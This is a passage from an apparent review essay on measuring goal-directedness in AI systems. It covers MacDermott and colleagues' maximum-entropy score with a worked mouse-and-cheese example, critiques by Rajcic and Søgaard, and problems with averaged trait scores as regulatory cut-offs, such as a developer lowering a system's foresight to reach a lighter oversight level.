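Instead of combining traits, one could define goal-directedness as a single quantity from the start. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this with "maximum entropy goal-directedness". It builds on Dennett's intentional stance by measuring how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. If researchers have a particular goal in mind, they write it as a utility function and calculate the score as follows:

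1. For each level of success that a system could have at the goal, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from an incompetent pursuer of the goal to a perfect one.
2. Choose the prediction that best fits what the system actually does.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the system's choices, and subtract the same figure for random guessing.

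If they don't know the goal, they consider a range of utility functions and take the highest score any of them gives.

In the main example, a mouse can smell whether cheese is to its left or its right, and moves one way or the other. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

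A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change these scores, which is an advantage over adding up arbitrary levels.

The number is a legitimate way to compare two mice in the same maze with the same goal, but other uses need care. Scores add up over decisions, so a mouse that is right 80% of the time in ten such choices scores about 1.9, well above the perfect mouse's 0.69 for a single choice. Dividing by the maximum possible score would fix this problem. The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested perfect players in a small grid world and found that the score fell as they enlarged the target area, because succeeding at an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69 for the goal of obtaining it, although they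 note that adding a minus sign would distinguish it from the perfect mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that someone has to decide exactly what the goal is. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour, and a mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. This was a practical problem in the grid world. When the target area was large, the players headed for its nearest squares, so they looked more strongly directed at those squares than at the area they were supposed to reach. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, it could be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Telling which is true requires modeling what each mouse thinks about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

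They also consider a maze with no cheese, where every mouse scores 0 for the goal of obtaining cheese, even one that searches every corner. Theories based on feedback had a similar problem, since they couldn't account for people who looked for the Holy Grail.

MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a low score may mean only that nobody measured the right variable. So the definition gives a number for each combination of system, environment and goal (or range of possible goals), not one number for each system.

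The score also doesn't capture most of the differences between the traits. A mouse that follows the smell out of habit and a mouse that plans a route both score 0.69 if they always reach the cheese. The scale of a system's goals is also hard to infer from the score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards tomorrow as towards next week. A high score for tomorrow therefore leaves open whether the system has any goals beyond tomorrow.

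### Cut-offs in rules

Regulators have a reason to want one number, because rules need cut-offs. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test that scores an AI system from 0 to 4 on each of five traits: purpose, foresight, volition (acting on its own initiative), temporal commitment and coherence. The average score places the system in one of five levels, and higher levels call for stricter oversight. An average of at least 2 puts a system in level 2, at least 3 in level 3, and at least 3.6 in level 4.

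A system that scores 4 on everything except volition, where it scores 0, averages 3.2. A system that scores 3 throughout averages 3.0. Both are in level 3, but the first never acts without instructions and the second often does, so they probably need different safeguards.

A developer could also get a system below a cut-off by making it worse. If the system with five 3s became worse at anticipating the consequences of its actions, and its foresight score fell to 2, its average would drop to 2.8. It would move to level 2 and face lighter oversight, while pursuing its aims just as persistently and with less idea of what they might lead to. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest limiting foresight as one way to reduce a system's level. But they also recommend extra limits on systems that combine strong commitment and initiative with poor foresight. A regulator could identify those systems only from the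 separate scores. They present the test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

Even a score for a single trait can group very different systems together. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, a system reaches level 3 by having complete control of a simulation, moderate influence through people, or a limited effect on the physical world. A rule that required an inspection at level 3 would apply equally to a program that controls everything in a video game and a robot that can move a few objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the scale's weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

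Wilson and colleagues criticise "levels" of autonomy for similar reasons, since a robot may manage by itself on a factory floor but not in a crowd. Yet they suggest matching controls to empowerment, which is also a single number. They say that agents with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints, while agents with the most need controls that work on their preferences. By that rule, the agent in their maze would need different controls after a single move, because the move changes its empowerment.

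Presgraves partly solved this problem by splitting his scale's original single score into one score for active behaviour and one for idle behaviour. Siri scores higher than ChatGPT when active (1.71 to 1.57) and lower when idle (0.29 to 0.86). A simple average would put ChatGPT ahead, but giving the active score nine times the weight of the idle score would put Siri ahead. He reports both scores and never combines them, although each is still an average of seven traits.

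A rule can set a clear cut-off without averaging the trait scores. It could require human approval for every system that scores at least 3 on both volition and temporal commitment, whatever its other scores. A developer could escape the requirement only by lowering one of those two traits. The regulator would still have to explain what a 3 means and why those traits matter, but wouldn't have to decide how many points of coherence make up for a lack of foresight.
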